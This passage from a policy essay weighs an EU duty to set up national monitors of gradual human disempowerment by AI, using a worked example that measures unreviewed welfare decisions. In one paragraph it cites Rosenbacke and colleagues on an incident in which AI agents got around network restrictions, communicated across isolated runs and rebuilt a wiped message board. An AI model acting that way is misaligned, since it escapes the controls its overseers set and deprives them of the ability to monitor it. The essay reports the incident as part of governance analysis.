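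The register shows that 10% of decisions have no human review. To test the other reviews, the monitor adds 400 invented claims with clear errors in the software's recommendation. Officials catch 240, or 60%. The monitor then estimates the share of decisions without effective review:

$$U = \frac{A + R\,(1-d)}{N} = \frac{100{,}000 + 500{,}000 \times 0.4}{1{,}000{,}000} = 30\%$$

Here $A$ is the number of fully automatic decisions, $R$ the number in which an official reviews a recommendation, $d$ the share of planted errors that officials catch, and $N$ the total number of decisions. With 400 test claims, the range from sampling error is about 28% to 32%. The formula is crude, because an official who misses 40% of planted errors has not ignored 40% of the files, but its result is much more informative than the register's 10%.

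Parliament has set a threshold of 25% in advance, and even the low end of the range is above it. The monitor reports this in a published opinion, along with its finding that officials have an average of four minutes per file. It recommends either more time for reviews or fewer automatic decisions.

The government could meet the threshold if officials caught 70% of errors instead of 60%, which would lower the reading to exactly 25%. It could also send some of the automatic decisions to officials. At the present catch rate, each transferred decision reduces the unreviewed total by only 0.6, so the government would have to transfer about 83,000. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 21,000 hours, or about 13 full-time staff.

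Instead, the minister replies after seven weeks that nearly all the fully automatic decisions grant simple claims, and that claimants now get their money in two days instead of 20. She argues that the reading should leave these decisions out because nobody needs protection from a quick approval.

This is a proper explanation, because the monitor can check it. It finds that 92,000 of the 100,000 automatic decisions were approvals. If it removes those approvals from both the numerator and the total, the reading becomes

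$$\frac{8{,}000 + 200{,}000}{908{,}000} \approx 23\%$$

which is below the threshold. The monitor accepts the point but reports that software refused 8,000 people without any human involvement, and that officials still miss four in ten errors. Parliament now has a more specific problem to discuss than "AI in welfare", although the minister has not yet changed anything.

The example also shows how much depends on definitions. No research supports a threshold of 25% over one of 15% or 40%. Accepting one reasonable argument about what to count changed the reading by seven points, and accepting an unreasonable one could change it just as much.

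### The case for a duty

Governments that would benefit most from a monitor are probably the least likely to create one, because it would mainly examine their own use of AI. A legal duty can overcome that reluctance, as it did in Poland, which had its fiscal council within about 20 months of the 2024 directive.

Starting early would also give monitors a baseline that they could not fully reconstruct later. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the loss of control may be too subtle to notice before people have ceded authority. If nobody records how officials decide claims in 2027, a researcher in 2035 will have little to compare with.

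Critics of the hypothesis also have reason to want the same record. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can deal with the problem as it emerges, but that works only if someone notices it emerging. Ten years of flat readings would also be some evidence that the critics were right. The worked example would be useful even if gradual disempowerment never happened, because claimants benefit when officials catch mistakes.

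### The case against

A fiscal council checks a government against a rule the government has already accepted, but a monitor of disempowerment would have no such rule. Its members would have to decide which kinds of human influence matter, and elected politicians could fairly question their authority to do so. Parliament can set the thresholds, as in the example, but it could then raise them whenever a reading became awkward.

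Targets also encourage evasion. An office that has to show human review can tell staff to keep each file open for ten minutes. Planting errors in test files makes this harder, though managers will learn what those files look like. Ministers may also treat a reading of 24% as proof that there is no problem.

Much of the power at stake lies with companies. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes to measure the power of the organisations that shape AI, which a count of welfare decisions would not capture. The reading in the example would be the same whether three foreign suppliers or 30 local ones ran the software in every office. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to stop a decision in time, with someone accountable for failing to do so. By that definition, a monitor that only audits and publishes would not provide control.

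The monitor may also come to depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues think human review of complex AI decisions may itself rely on more AI. A staff of 25 cannot read a million files, so it would need software to find patterns in them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that courts and legislators could use AI to examine the substance of official decisions cheaply, where they now mostly check procedure. Both could be right, since a monitor might understand far more with AI's help and still be unable to tell when that help was wrong. The monitor could at least have people recheck a random sample, and could avoid using the same supplier as the offices it examines.

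A serious objection is that an EU mandate would work too slowly. A little over 14 years passed between the first fiscal directive, in November 2011, and the start of Poland's fiscal council, the last of the 27 member states' councils. In 2026 AI agents changed their behaviour far faster than that. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount an incident in which agents at OpenAI got around network restrictions and communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. If a government had two months to answer its monitor, agents could change their behaviour again well before it replied.

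The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mandate, because Poland had no duty to create a council for most of those 14 years. Institutions also change more slowly than software. As of May 2026, seven of the 12 indicators in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) showed no evidence that AI was transforming the economy. At that pace, yearly readings might be enough. But a monitor that took four years to set up could miss the period that mattered, and *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

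The design also has a weakness, because comply or explain relies on ministers fearing voters and the press. If the hypothesis is right, that fear fades as governments come to need people less, so the monitor would lose influence just as its readings got worse. It could help early on, when a bad report can still damage a minister politically, but it would be a poor final safeguard.

### Three alternatives

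A single EU body would be quicker to set up and would need only one team. It could also demand data from large AI companies with more authority than Malta or Latvia could. CCCEP (2020), a British research centre on climate policy, made a related case for an independent EU climate adviser, and noted that countries without a national body were at a disadvantage. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a single international organisation, independent of any one state and of industry, to watch for signs that advanced AI agents are escaping control. This approach suits systems that operate across borders better than it suits welfare offices, because an EU body would know little about how those offices work and no national minister would have to answer it in parliament.

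The EU could instead widen the remit of existing authorities. *Between Niti and Nyaya* recommends that governments designate an agency to answer for diffuse harms. Data protection authorities would be an obvious candidate because they are strongly independent, but a yearly survey of a whole government would need the same staff who handle complaints. National audit offices might do the job better because they already examine how public bodies work. The AI Act authorities are a poor choice for now because many states have not finished setting them up.

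Voluntary national pilots need no treaty basis and could start within months. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at 50 older control mechanisms and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging, although the list presumably leaves out many mechanisms that began the same way but failed and were forgotten.

The UK's AI Security Institute shows how fragile a voluntary body can be. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, and the government left out bias, discrimination and wider harms to society. Nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses the institute access to a model. A pilot on disempowerment could lose its remit just as easily after an embarrassing result.

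Pilots could still show whether anyone can measure this reliably, which the EU would need to know before imposing a mandate. Three governments could count the same type of benefit decision for two years, plant the same test errors and swap teams to repeat each other's measurements. If two teams found 30% and 31% in the same offices, the EU would have an indicator that it could write into law, but if they found 15% and 45%, figures collected under a mandate would not be comparable across the 27 member states.
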